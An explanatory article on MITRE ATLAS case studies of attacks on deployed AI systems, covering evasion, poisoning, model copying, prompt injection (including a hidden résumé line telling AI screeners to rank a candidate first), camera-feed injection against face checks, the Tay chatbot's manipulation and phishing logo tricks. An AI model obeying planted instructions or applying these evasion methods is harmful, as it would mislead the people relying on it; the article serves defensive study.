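# MITRE ATLAS case studies: attacks on deployed machine learning systems and who carried them out

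## What an ATLAS case study is and how to read one

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public knowledge base of how attackers target AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centers for the federal government, maintains it with help from companies, universities and security groups. Besides a catalog of attack methods, ATLAS contains several dozen case studies, each describing step by step how somebody attacked a particular AI system or its users.

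ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix, a joint release by Microsoft and MITRE. Microsoft's announcement, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), cited a survey in which 25 of 28 businesses told Microsoft they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The matrix copied the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older and widely used catalog of how intruders behave inside computer networks, so that security analysts would not have to learn a new one. In spring 2021 more organizations joined for a second version, and the project took its present name (Eidson, *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*). MITRE opened the website that June with 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). Releases are now monthly, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter,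 2026; CTID is MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense). In release 2026.07, the case numbers run up to AML.CS0067.

ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic and technique. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given step, and a technique is the method used to achieve it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) data file lists 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. For example, Reconnaissance is gathering information about a victim, Exfiltration is stealing data, and Impact is disrupting or manipulating the victim's systems. The other two tactics are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers every way of getting enough access to a model to use or inspect it, from a public web interface to full knowledge of its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a specific model, some of which attackers can do on their own machines, where defenders can't see it. One technique can serve several tactics.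 For example, MITRE files evading a model under Defense Evasion in a case where researchers hid malware traffic from a detector, and under Impact in a case where the goal was to make the model give a wrong answer.

ATLAS accepts some evidence that ATT&CK excludes. MITRE's *Contribute*, the page for people who want to add to ATT&CK, rules out "lab-only proofs of concept" and behaviors known only from exercises by red teams, which are groups authorized to attack a system in order to test it. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as based on observations of real attacks and also on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. A method's inclusion in ATT&CK is therefore evidence that an intruder has used it, but for a method in ATLAS the reader has to check the labels and grades that MITRE attaches.

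According to MITRE's *Case Studies Page* from the project's early period, MITRE and its partners chose the first cases for their impact on production systems (those in actual use), and then for variety in the types of attack, the attackers, the hosting arrangements and the uses of the systems. The attackers ranged "from average user" to, in effect, a fully equipped red team. Anyone proposing a new case had to check that the attack exploited a weakness in a commercial system in production, and that they had permission to share the case or had already published it. A case that the victim kept quiet about would not easily meet these conditions.

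### The fields of a case record

A record opens with a name and a summary of a paragraph or more, followed by short fields. *Type* is either Incident or Exercise. *Actor* is whoever carried out the attack: a named team, a loose crowd such as "4chan Users", or "Unknown". *Target* is usually a product, though in some supply chain cases it is the product's users. *Reporter* is whoever disclosed the attack. For example, McAfee's threat researchers are the reporter in a case of poisoned samples on VirusTotal, a service for sharing malware samples. Exercises usually have no reporter, since the people who did the work also published it.

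The *date* needs careful reading. MITRE stores a full calendar date and, in a second field, its precision: Day, Month or Year. The VirusTotal case is dated 1 January 2020 with the precision Year, so only the year is meaningful. The precision field can itself be doubtful. An exercise by MITRE's own red team against a face identification service has the same date with the precision Day, but New Year's Day looks like a placeholder. The date also marks different events in different cases. For a malicious package that got into PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, it is 25 December 2022, the first day of the compromise. For a flaw that Microsoft found in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, an AI agent that works on code repositories, it is 5 June 2026, the day of Microsoft's blog post, more than five weeks after Microsoft had told Anthropic. Each record also has creation and modification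 dates, which are unrelated to the attack.

*References* link to the original reports. Some records have a long list, with court announcements and newspaper articles. Others have none, including the VirusTotal case and three red-team exercises from 2020, so readers can't trace those accounts further back than ATLAS.

The steps sit in a separate part of the data file. Each has a number (S00, S01 and so on), a sentence or two on what the attacker did, the technique (the method used), the tactic (the purpose), and a pointer to the next step, which it made possible. The raw file lists the steps by technique number rather than in the order of the attack, so a reader going straight down the page will often see the result before the preparation.

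### Incident, Exercise and the three grades of evidence

MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes its new case studies as based on "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises", and the two labels, Incident and Exercise, roughly match that distinction. An Incident is a case that somebody reported as happening outside a test. An Exercise is a demonstration or test by researchers or a red team.

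A case study labelled Incident may describe the work of security researchers, and one labelled Exercise may describe an attack on a live service. In one Incident, the actor was a group of security researchers from the firm spiderSilk. The target was Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition to police forces, whose code repository let anyone register an account. The last two steps describe what an adversary could have done with that access, not what anyone did. The actor in one Exercise attacked MathGPT, a public web application with real users that answered mathematics questions, obtained its secret key for the underlying model, and afterwards told its operators. The label Exercise covers teams that had the owner's permission as well as outsiders who did not. To find a real adversary, someone who acted without permission for gain or to do harm, a reader has to check the type and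 the actor together, and often the summary as well.

The maturity grade answers a different question. It belongs to a technique, not to a case. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced it in September 2025 as the level of evidence behind a technique's use, with three values:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has been effective in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
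- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

Techniques for finding and collecting public material include examples of all three grades. MITRE rates searching journals and conference proceedings as Feasible, the broader technique of searching open technical databases as Demonstrated, and acquiring public AI artifacts, such as models and datasets, as Realized. Because the grade reflects the best evidence from any source, a case study that describes only a test can contain a Realized step. The grade also doesn't measure frequency, since one incident is enough for a technique to be rated Realized.

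### Five kinds of attack

Most of the case studies turn on a handful of methods, alone or in combination.

Evasion means changing an input so that a model misjudges it, without changing the model. A seller of counterfeit handbags might blur the logo in a photograph just enough that a marketplace's automatic checker passes the listing, though any buyer still recognizes the brand. In the textbook formulation, f(x) is the model's answer to an input x, and the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x) while the size of δ stays below some limit ε. Beyond that limit, people would notice the change or the input would no longer serve its purpose.

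To poison a model, an attacker corrupts its training data, or the finished model itself, so that it later behaves wrongly. A restaurant owner who gets friends to post hundreds of glowing reviews poisons the recommendation system that learns from those reviews, and the system keeps giving bad recommendations after the friends stop. MITRE often files this technique under Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold.

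An attacker can also copy a model using only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs without seeing the model's internals. For example, a competitor of a website that estimates house prices could submit tens of thousands of property descriptions and train its own model on the descriptions and the estimates returned. The copy is valuable as stolen work, and it is also a proxy model, on which an attacker can test attacks privately before trying them on the original. Microsoft reported in 2020 that, in its experience, model theft was not the attacker's final goal and led to evasion. At that time, MITRE distinguished replication, which yields a working equivalent of generally lower fidelity, from extraction, which yields a copy comparable to the original.

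Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes text that a language model then follows as an instruction. It works because language models receive their operator's instructions and everyone else's text in the same input and can't reliably tell them apart. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in content that the model will read on someone else's behalf. For example, a job applicant might add a line in white letters to a résumé, telling any AI screener to rank the candidate first. The recruiter wouldn't see the line, but the model would read it as an instruction.

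A supply chain attack reaches the victim through something the victim gets from someone else. An attacker might buy a popular browser extension from its author and put a password stealer into the next update, which thousands of people install because they trusted the last one. AI systems add datasets and ready-made models to the supply chain, since developers routinely download these from strangers along with ordinary software.

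Some cases involve no AI-specific methods. MITRE noted in its early account of the Clearview case that the researchers had used no adversarial machine learning, only an account on a misconfigured server.

### A short record from start to finish: Microsoft Edge AI Evasion

Case AML.CS0011, Microsoft Edge AI Evasion, is among the briefest in the collection. "Edge" here refers to computing on devices close to where data is produced, such as cameras or factory equipment, rather than in a distant data center. It does not refer to the web browser. The type is Exercise, the actor is Microsoft's Azure Red Team, the target is a "New Microsoft AI Product" for running AI at the edge, and the date is February 2020, with no day given. The record has no reporter and no references. MITRE breaks the attack into five steps.

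| Step | What the team did | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| S00 | Gathered information about the target model | Search Open Technical Databases | Reconnaissance |
| S01 | Found and obtained the public base model | Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Resource Development |
| S02 | Sent queries and studied the answers | Access through the model's inference interface | AI Model Access |
| S03 | Altered an image automatically, again and again | Craft Adversarial Data, black-box variant | AI Attack Staging |
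| S04 | Fed in the altered image and got a wrong answer | Evade the model | Impact |

The attack depends on the second step. Companies often build a product by adapting a publicly downloadable base model with their own data, so anyone who identifies the base model has a good approximation of the product before sending it any requests. The Azure team then sent images to the public version and studied its inferences, meaning its answers to those inputs. In the fourth step, the team built a system that kept altering an image, in ways the human eye could not notice, until the model answered incorrectly. Such systems generally make a small change, query the model, keep the change if it moved the answer closer to an error, and repeat. MITRE's entry does not identify the algorithm the team used. The last step is the misclassification. Although the whole case is a test, its second step uses a technique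 that MITRE rates as Realized.

In an older version of the same case, MITRE wrote that the team carried out offline evasion, working on a copy away from the target, and then online evasion of the product. The current version leaves this out. Its third step refers to the public model and its fifth only to "the ML model", so a reader cannot tell whether the altered image fooled the product or the public model it came from. This matters to a defender because an image that fools one model does not always fool another, even a closely related one.

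The entry also omits numbers. It gives no success rate, so the team may have fooled the model with one image out of one or one out of a thousand. It gives no query count, which would indicate whether a limit on requests could have stopped the attack or an alert operator could have spotted it. It also omits how large the changes were and who judged them invisible. ATLAS has no dedicated fields for such figures, though contributors to some other cases include them in the text of the steps.

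An outsider can't fill the gaps either. In the older version, the reporter is Microsoft and the source is "None", so Microsoft is the attacker, the owner of the target and the only witness. That is no reason to disbelieve the account, since a company gains little by inventing a weakness in its own product. But the case supports only the claim that this route worked at least once, for a team with the owner's consent. The record doesn't show whether anyone at Microsoft noticed the queries as they arrived, or whether the company changed the product afterwards.

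## Fraud that beat face and identity checks

Three ATLAS case studies describe how criminals get past the automated checks that banks and government offices use to verify people's identities online. Prosecutors in Shanghai and California brought two of the schemes to court. The third case study covers a tool on sale to fraudsters. MITRE labels each of the three an Incident.

In a remote identity check, the user usually supplies personal details, often with a photograph of an identity document, and then films their own face. Face matching software compares that face with the photograph on the document or in an official file. Liveness detection looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, because otherwise anyone with a printed photograph could pass. The three frauds attacked different parts of the check.

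### The camera hijack in Shanghai

The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* is the fullest account in English. It relays a report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, a state newspaper, based on information from prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou District. The prosecutors had charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who they said had been operating since 2018.

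The group first bought other people's personal information and high-definition photographs of their faces on an online black market. Such material was cheap. In July 2020, Yan, Yan and Chen (2020), in *谁在出卖我们的人脸信息？*, described a seller who offered them 20,000 sets of face photographs at half a yuan (about seven US cents) a set. His samples showed people holding up their identity cards.

The group then used an app to turn the still photographs into short videos in which the people nodded, shook their heads, blinked and opened their mouths. Other gangs used the same technique. Xinhua's *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022) reports that when police in Hefei raided one gang in April 2021, the suspects were at their computers making such videos and had more than ten gigabytes of citizens' face data sorted into folders. One suspect said the price was 2 to 10 yuan per video.

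The third thing the attackers used was an altered phone. According to Prompt Risk DB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS steps, they obtained customized versions of Android and a virtual camera application. A virtual camera appears to other apps as a camera but supplies whatever video its user chooses. One suspect told the Xinhua Daily Telegraph that the phone's real camera never started during the face check and the tax system received the prepared video instead.

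The system accepted the video and logged the fraudsters in as somebody else. MITRE files this evasion of the model under the tactic Initial Access, because getting past the face check let the fraudsters into the tax system. They then used that access to issue official invoices for sales that had never taken place, through a shell company that claimed to sell leather bags.

### Why the liveness check accepted a video file

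*Biometric Authentication Under Threat* (Chen, Ma and Ma, 2019), by researchers at the Chinese internet company Tencent, describes the usual steps in a biometric check: the device captures the face, software prepares the image, a liveness test runs, and matching comes last. The paper lists video injection, which replaces the captured signal with another, among the attacks on this process.

Liveness detection was developed to counter a cruder kind of fraud, the presentation attack, in which someone holds a fake up to a real camera. John Spencer of the biometrics firm Veridium described to the Wall Street Journal the classic version, in which the attacker prints a photograph of the victim, cuts out the eyes and wears it as a mask. He said he could break almost all systems within an hour using such methods. But a good liveness test can catch many of these fakes, because paper has a flat texture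 and a screen held to a lens produces reflections, visible edges and interference patterns.

An injected video has none of those flaws, because no paper or screen was held up to a camera. The test receives only a sequence of images, and it may correctly detect a face that blinks and nods. But this shows that the person is at the phone now only if the images have just come from the phone's camera, and injected images have not. Improving the model that examines the faces does not change where the images come from.

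Prepared footage is harder to use when a face check requires movements in an unpredictable order, though an attacker with a clip for each movement can try to play the right one. It is unclear from the prosecutors' account whether the tax system varied its requests.

Face checks are vulnerable partly because of how the apps are designed. In many apps, the phone takes the pictures and a server checks them, so the person being verified controls the first stage. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) examined the whole system, whereas earlier work had mostly tested whether the face models could withstand attack. Most of the apps tested were vulnerable to at least one of four attacks, which needed as little as a single photograph of the victim.

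One remedy is to secure the path from the camera to the server, for instance by having a protected chip in the phone certify each image. Zhang (2024), in *安全摄像头的探索与实践*, presented secure cameras as a way to stop deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images or video of a person) from being injected into a live image stream. Zhang spoke for IIFAA, an industry alliance that the Chinese payments company Ant Group founded with others in 2015. The alliance's standards run on more than 1.6 billion devices. Ant Group's security team also reported the Shanghai case in ATLAS. The company is therefore likely to know the problem well, but it also has some reason to favor a solution that its own alliance can supply.

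Under Deepfake Detection in its catalog of defenses, MITRE recommends looking for unnatural facial movements, pixel-level flaws and odd blinking. These checks might have caught an animated photograph like those Wu and Zhou used, but they would be much less useful against a recording of a real person, whose blinking is natural. 404 Media's *Inside the Face Fraud Factory* describes an underground site that sells such recordings, in which people look up, blink and rotate their heads against a plain background, ready for use in selfie checks.

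### What the 77 million dollars measures

MITRE writes that the two individuals "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million". The record's only reference is Parmy Olson's July 2021 Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2021) reposted in *How AI-Driven ID Systems Have Made People's Faces Hackers Next Target*. Olson, citing the March report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, wrote that prosecutors had accused the pair of stealing more than $77 million.

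The South China Morning Post, working from the same report, writes that the false invoices "were valued at" 500 million yuan, or 76.2 million dollars, which is very different from saying that 500 million yuan was stolen. The small difference between the two dollar figures is probably due to exchange rates, since 500 million yuan was worth a little over 77 million dollars in July 2021.

A Chinese tax invoice is the official proof that a sale took place. A company that buys a false one can claim a cost it never had, which lowers its reported profit and its tax. The issuer earns a fee, normally a small fraction of the amount on the invoice. Nobody has published the fee in this case, but at a hypothetical 2 percent, invoices for 500 million yuan would have brought in 10 million yuan, about 1.5 million dollars. The treasury's loss would differ from both amounts and depend on how the buyers used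 the invoices.

The 77 million dollars is the face value of the invoices, and the more careful of the two accounts does not support MITRE's word "collect". This misreading is common. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* cites the South China Morning Post but says the pair "allegedly" netted the full 500 million yuan. *Hitting back at hack attacks* (2023), a feature from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, gives only the value of the invoices, 76.2 million dollars over two years.

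*虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (Yuan, 2021), a report from a later briefing by the same Hongkou prosecutors, describes a face recognition crime discovered during a very large false-invoice case. The perpetrators turned purchased portraits into videos of nodding and blinking faces and used them to pass face recognition on a government platform, so that the invoice issuers could commit their fraud. They did the same for other customers on apps for government services, security, payments and shopping. The courts held them liable for infringing citizens' personal information.

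Yuan gives no names and no amount, so linking this account to Wu and Zhou is an inference from the district, the method and the type of fraud. If the inference is right, ATLAS has treated two groups as one. The people who beat the face check would be a service provider, and the 500 million yuan would be one client's turnover on paper. This matters more to defenders than the sum, because a provider with many clients will use the same method on other systems.

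MITRE dates the scheme to 2020, with the precision Year, although it began in 2018. One possible reason is that the authorities uncovered it in 2020, which fits CUHK's description of "the 2020 case" and a two-year run. Another is that Ant Group's team contributed the case to MITRE that year. MITRE created the record on 3 December 2020, the month before the prosecutors posted their notice on the messaging service WeChat and seven months before the article the record now cites, so the first version can't have rested on that article. Most likely the team contributed a general description of the attack, and MITRE added the story of the two individuals and their 77 million dollars later. The summary still opens by describing "this type of camera hijack attack" before it mentions anyone in China.

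### Wigs and forged licenses at ID.me

In the American case, the fraud beat checks run by ID.me, a company that verifies identities for government agencies, including California's unemployment office. ID.me asked applicants for a photo of an identity document and a selfie, and checked that the two showed the same person. Beating this check did not require an altered phone.

According to the US Justice Department, a New Jersey man used stolen identities to file at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021, and obtained at least $3.4 million. He had forged driver's licenses that combined the victims' details with photographs of himself in various wigs. When ID.me asked for a selfie, he wore the wig shown on the license. California then paid benefits in the victims' names, and he withdrew the money from cash machines. In May 2023 a federal court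 sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The sentence also covered a second fraud.

The face match was correct every time, because the man in the selfie was the man pictured on the license. But the name on the license was not his. A more accurate face matcher would have accepted him with greater confidence. Only examining the document or comparing it with the state's own license records could have exposed the fraud.

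This fits poorly with the idea of evasion as altering an input to make a model misjudge it. If software inspected the licenses and accepted them as genuine, it was fooled by competent forgeries of the kind that have also fooled bank clerks. As in the Shanghai case, the fraudsters beat the system around the face model. They replaced the model's input in Shanghai and the reference it compared faces against in California.

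The wigs did not help him pass the face match, since both pictures showed the same man anyway. Perhaps they were meant to stop a human reviewer, or a search across accounts, from noticing one face under many names. Such a search can work. Olson describes a customer of the insurer Lemonade who put on a blond wig and lipstick in 2017 to claim for a stolen 5,000-dollar camera. Lemonade's software flagged the video, and the company found that he had already made a successful claim as himself. Comparing each new face with all earlier ones is a greater threat to a man with dozens of identities than comparing it with one license.

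The 3.4 million dollars is also a firmer number than the 77 million because it is money paid out. The "at least" indicates that it covers the part investigators could trace. Measured by money paid out, the case with the much smaller headline figure may have been more profitable.

### ProKYC, a tool for sale

By 2024 fraudsters could buy the tools used in the Shanghai scheme as a package. Researchers at Cato Networks, a network security company, reported that October on the package, called ProKYC after the "know your customer" rules that require financial firms to verify who opens an account. It forges an identity document with an invented face, makes a deepfake video of that face performing the requested movements, and feeds the video to the verification service in place of a camera. Its sellers advertised it for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and other financial services.

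Wu and Zhou needed a real person's photograph because the tax system already had a particular person on record. A company signing up a new customer often has nothing to compare the face with except the document the customer has just submitted, so an invented face can pass if the document and video match. By producing both, ProKYC automates the trick with the licenses as well as the trick with the camera.

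MITRE labels the case an Incident and gives the actor as ProKYC, a cybercriminal group. The label is defensible because criminals did build and sell the tool, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that the case documents a completed fraud. MITRE describes how a buyer could use the tool and names no defrauded exchange. The evidence that the tool works is a demonstration video by the sellers, who had a product to promote.

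Security testers have since shown that the general approach works. iProov's red team used the same route to get a live deepfake past a mobile identity check. In *KYC*, Tellier and Desmonts (2026) discuss using generative video to get past online age checks and call the new models formidable and accessible tools for attackers. They write for Synacktiv, a firm that sells security testing. They cite France's PVID framework for remote identity verification as an attempt to counter the threat.

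### How common is camera-feed injection?

Official figures for 2025 and 2026 give a sense of scale but don't show how often this method was used. *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes a network in Qingdao that made more than 50,000 moving face videos to get past face checks and register fake accounts. The summary, which the OECD marks as AI-generated, leaves out how customers presented the videos. Some may have replaced a camera feed, and others may have held a second screen up to a phone. The number of videos also doesn't show how many accounts were opened. Still, 50,000 videos from one network suggest a business with regular customers.

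In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, warned banks about deepfakes in identity checks. Its list of warning signs included the use of a third-party webcam plugin during a live check, so it evidently thought banks might encounter replaced video feeds. FinCEN did not estimate how often this happened.

Precise numbers come mostly from companies that sell defenses against these attacks. iProov, which sells face verification, reported in 2025 that attacks through virtual cameras had risen by 2,665 percent in a year. An increase that large usually means the starting number was small, and the figure covers only attacks that iProov's systems detected among its own customers. iProov's sales depend on banks taking the threat seriously, but it may be right, since a company that monitors many identity checks sees attacks that the police don't.

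ID.me's figures have the same bias and another one. The company told Olson that from June 2020 to January 2021 it counted over 80,000 attempts to cheat the selfie check at its client agencies, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of others. Its chief executive said that by February 2021 the number that got through had fallen to single digits among millions of claims. Both figures help ID.me sell its service, the first by making fraud look like a serious threat and the second by making the checks look effective. The company can also count only the frauds it notices, so a man in a wig whose selfie matched his license would have been recorded as a successful verification.

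Court records are free of that commercial interest, but prosecutors stop collecting evidence once they have enough for a charge. To convict someone of wire fraud, they must prove the deception and the money, but they needn't explain why the software accepted a forged license or how many forgeries it rejected first. The records also cover only people who were caught, often because the money led back to them, so we learn little from them about people who used the same method for smaller sums.

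The Shanghai case also has less independent support than its press coverage suggests. ATLAS relies on the Wall Street Journal, which relied on the Xinhua Daily Telegraph. The South China Morning Post used the same Xinhua report, and Biometric Update took its story from the Post. All of these reports trace back to one prosecutor's office and one unnamed suspect. There is little reason to doubt the suspect's description of the hijacked camera, because it is specific and agrees with what security researchers had already shown to be possible. But he could describe only his side of the fraud. The tax office would know how many videos its system rejected before it accepted one, but no reporter quotes the office.

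## Real attempts to mislead chatbots and detectors

In four other ATLAS Incidents, people tried to mislead a chatbot or a detector. Unlike in the identity frauds, there was no money to trace and there were no suspects to question. The evidence is tweets, uploaded files and screenshots, from which others had to infer what the attackers wanted and whether they succeeded.

### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Its designers wanted it to amuse people and sound like a young, good-natured American woman, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft's research and Bing search teams also built it to study "conversational training". IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as promising that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's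 Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, described it the day after the launch as an experiment in "real-time machine learning".

Within hours Tay was repeating abuse, and according to eWeek it then began producing racially and politically charged tweets of its own. Tay ran for less than a day and, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended the account, an average of more than one a second.

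On Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that some users had made "a coordinated effort" to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, published an apology, which Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Lee blamed a coordinated attack by "a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft had built filters and tested the bot on a small group of users, but Lee accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing this kind of abuse. He promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

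The Next Web (2016) pointed out that he did not explain the vulnerability. The usual explanation came from outside the company. PCWorld reported that many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that Tay had both repeated the phrase that followed and learned it.

### Did the users poison Tay, or only make it repeat them?

A bot can repeat a slur at a user's request without any change to its model or data. A poisoned bot has learned the abuse and would go on to produce it for people who had not asked for it.

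MITRE calls the case "Tay Poisoning". It writes that earlier chatbots followed scripts, whereas conversations could directly influence Tay, and that the abuse eventually led Tay to post similar content at other users. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) also write in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that Tay "learned on-the-fly and was poisoned", but by ordinary people who used no machine learning technique.

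Some evidence supports this reading. Tay's website advertised that the bot learned from conversation. eWeek distinguished the parroting from the later tweets, and Lee wrote, according to PCWorld, that AI systems feed off both positive and negative interactions with people. But a chatbot can write an offensive sentence that nobody dictated without having learned anything lasting. A leading question may be enough if the bot tends to agree with whoever is talking. The bot may also imitate the last few messages of a conversation and forget them when the conversation ends. And some of Tay's language may have come from the material Microsoft trained it on before launch.

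IBTimes UK reproduced a tweet from 24 March, the day after the launch, in which Tay told a user "i love feminism now". This fits the idea of an agreeable bot, because a bot that abusers had thoroughly retrained would be less likely to write that. But it is one tweet out of 96,000, and someone at Microsoft may already have been intervening.

Lee's reference to a "specific vulnerability" in his apology also favors the simpler account. A repeat command that bypassed the filters would fit that phrase better than Tay's learning from everyone who talked to it, which was its stated purpose. Still, Lee could have meant a particular fault in how Tay learned.

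Raff and colleagues add little independent support, because they mention Tay only as an opening illustration and take the example from earlier publications. They also note that a 2022 survey of poisoning attacks identified no real-life examples. The survey either overlooked Tay or did not count it.

Microsoft could answer the question by checking its records to see whether the model or its stored replies changed during those hours, and whether the abuse continued in conversations where nobody had used the repeat command. Until it does, the safest conclusion is that users made Tay repeat offensive text and may also have changed what it said to others. MITRE presents the second claim as fact in its title.

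The evidence about the attackers is also thin. Microsoft inferred coordination, presumably from its logs, and had a reason to emphasize attackers because the incident had embarrassed it. Wikipedia cites Madhumita Murgia, a journalist at The Telegraph, who expected Microsoft to present the affair as a well-meaning experiment and start a debate about hateful Twitter users. MITRE lists the actor as "4chan Users", after the anonymous message board, but Microsoft's statements in the press that week mention only "some users" and "a subset of people". We also don't know whether anyone meant to corrupt a training process, since the users may only have wanted to see a corporate chatbot say something vile.

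### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

Antivirus companies train and update their detectors on malware samples, many of which come from shared collections such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file. An attacker could therefore try to corrupt a detector's training data without breaking into the company that trains it. The VirusTotal case in ATLAS may have been an attempt to do this. MITRE's summary of the case is a single paragraph with no references.

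Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. They traced the rise to a large number of samples uploaded to the sharing platform within a short time.

They then compared the samples and found equivalent text strings, such as messages and file names, and code that was between 74 and 98 percent similar. Every sample also had the same compile time, a timestamp of when the program was built from its source code. Criminal groups build each new version of their ransomware separately, so the timestamps normally differ. Here somebody had apparently built the program once and then altered the finished file many times.

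McAfee's researchers concluded that this person had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's machine code by replacing instructions with others that have the same effect, much as one could add 1 twice instead of adding 2. Each rewritten file has a new digital fingerprint, so a scanner that only looks up the fingerprints of known malware will miss it. The text and the timestamp can stay the same, which is how the variants were identified.

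Some of the variants did not run and were harmless, but according to MITRE they still counted as members of the same ransomware family. These mislabeled files are the closest thing in the summary to poisoned data.

If a company trains a classifier on 100 genuine samples of a ransomware family and 900 mutants of a single file, the classifier will mostly learn what that one file looks like and may get worse at recognizing the others. The broken files may also teach it to flag harmless code as dangerous. This can happen only if the company adds the files to its training set, keeps their label, retrains the model and deploys the new version.

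MITRE's summary reports only how the samples were labeled. It doesn't identify a model trained on them or a detector that became less accurate, so it doesn't show that the uploads corrupted a deployed model. McAfee's researchers found that the samples shared strings and had identical timestamps, so a company could easily have protected itself by discarding the duplicates.

The researchers had good evidence for how the files were made, but the motive is harder to infer. VirusTotal runs each uploaded file through many antivirus products and displays their verdicts, so it is an obvious place to test which products still recognize a mutated file. A criminal might do that before an attack, but so might a student or a security researcher. The large number of samples doesn't distinguish them, because any of them could generate hundreds of variants with a short script. The broken variants are ambiguous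 too, since someone testing an evasion method would prefer files that work, but an automatic tool produces some that don't.

### Phishing pages with blurred logos

A phishing page imitates a real login page so that visitors will type in their passwords. One way to catch it is to examine what the page looks like. If it shows a bank's logo but its web address does not belong to the bank, it is probably a fake.

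*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines whether criminals attack machine learning detectors with the adversarial examples that researchers study. These are inputs with changes the attacker has calculated to evade the model. An attacker who knows the model can use its gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much a small change would move the model's score. The attacker then shifts many pixels slightly, each in the direction that helps evade detection.

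In August 2022 the team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They next asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector. They do not name the company, but two of the six authors worked at Norton Research Group, which MITRE lists as the reporter of the case.

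The detector combined several image classifiers to score how likely a page was to be phishing. One matched logos to brands, another compared the page with known sites, and another looked for forms to fill in. The system blocked or allowed most pages automatically and sent uncertain cases to human analysts, whose judgments also helped to improve it. The phishers could see none of this. To find out whether the detector had classed a page as phishing, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

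Apruzzese and colleagues restricted their search to the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most often in July 2022. The detector analyzed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and was unsure about 9,174. Two of the authors independently reviewed screenshots of these, looking for possible adversarial examples, and met to agree on the results. They stopped when they had found 100, after looking at 4,600 screenshots, about half. The detector had been unsure about the pages they discarded because those pages looked unlike anything in its training data, for example because a brand had introduced a new logo.

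The two authors examined half of the month's uncertain pages, and the 100 pages were about 2 percent of that half. If the other half was similar, about 200 would have qualified, a tiny share of everything the system analyzed.

The team counted these tricks on the 100 pages:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
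| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms, or a grid of forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background, especially behind the logo | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, because some pages combined several tricks. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name.

Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking all interfere with optical character recognition, the software that reads text in images. A detector that cannot read the company name may not identify the company the page imitates, and then it cannot flag the web address as a mismatch. A visitor can still recognize a slightly blurred logo. Phishers have used such methods for decades, and none requires knowledge of the model.

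### Did the pages get past the detector?

MITRE calls the evasion "attempted" in the title of its record. It reports that pages with altered logos fooled the classifier that detects brand imitations, but that other parts of the system flagged them. Apruzzese and colleagues give an account less favorable to the company, in which the system's result was uncertain and a person had to decide. In both accounts, the pages got past one component but were noticed. A delay may still help a phisher, who needs the page to stay reachable only until enough victims have visited it.

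MITRE dates the case to December 2022, the month in which the paper appeared. The pages are from July.

The sampling limits what anyone can conclude about the attackers' methods. The analysts never saw pages that the detector confidently allowed or blocked, so the 100 sampled pages exclude both perfect attacks and the clumsiest ones. Someone who computed an adversarial example against this detector would aim for a confident "allow". The attackers certainly used the tricks in the table, but the study would have had difficulty finding more sophisticated attacks if there were any.

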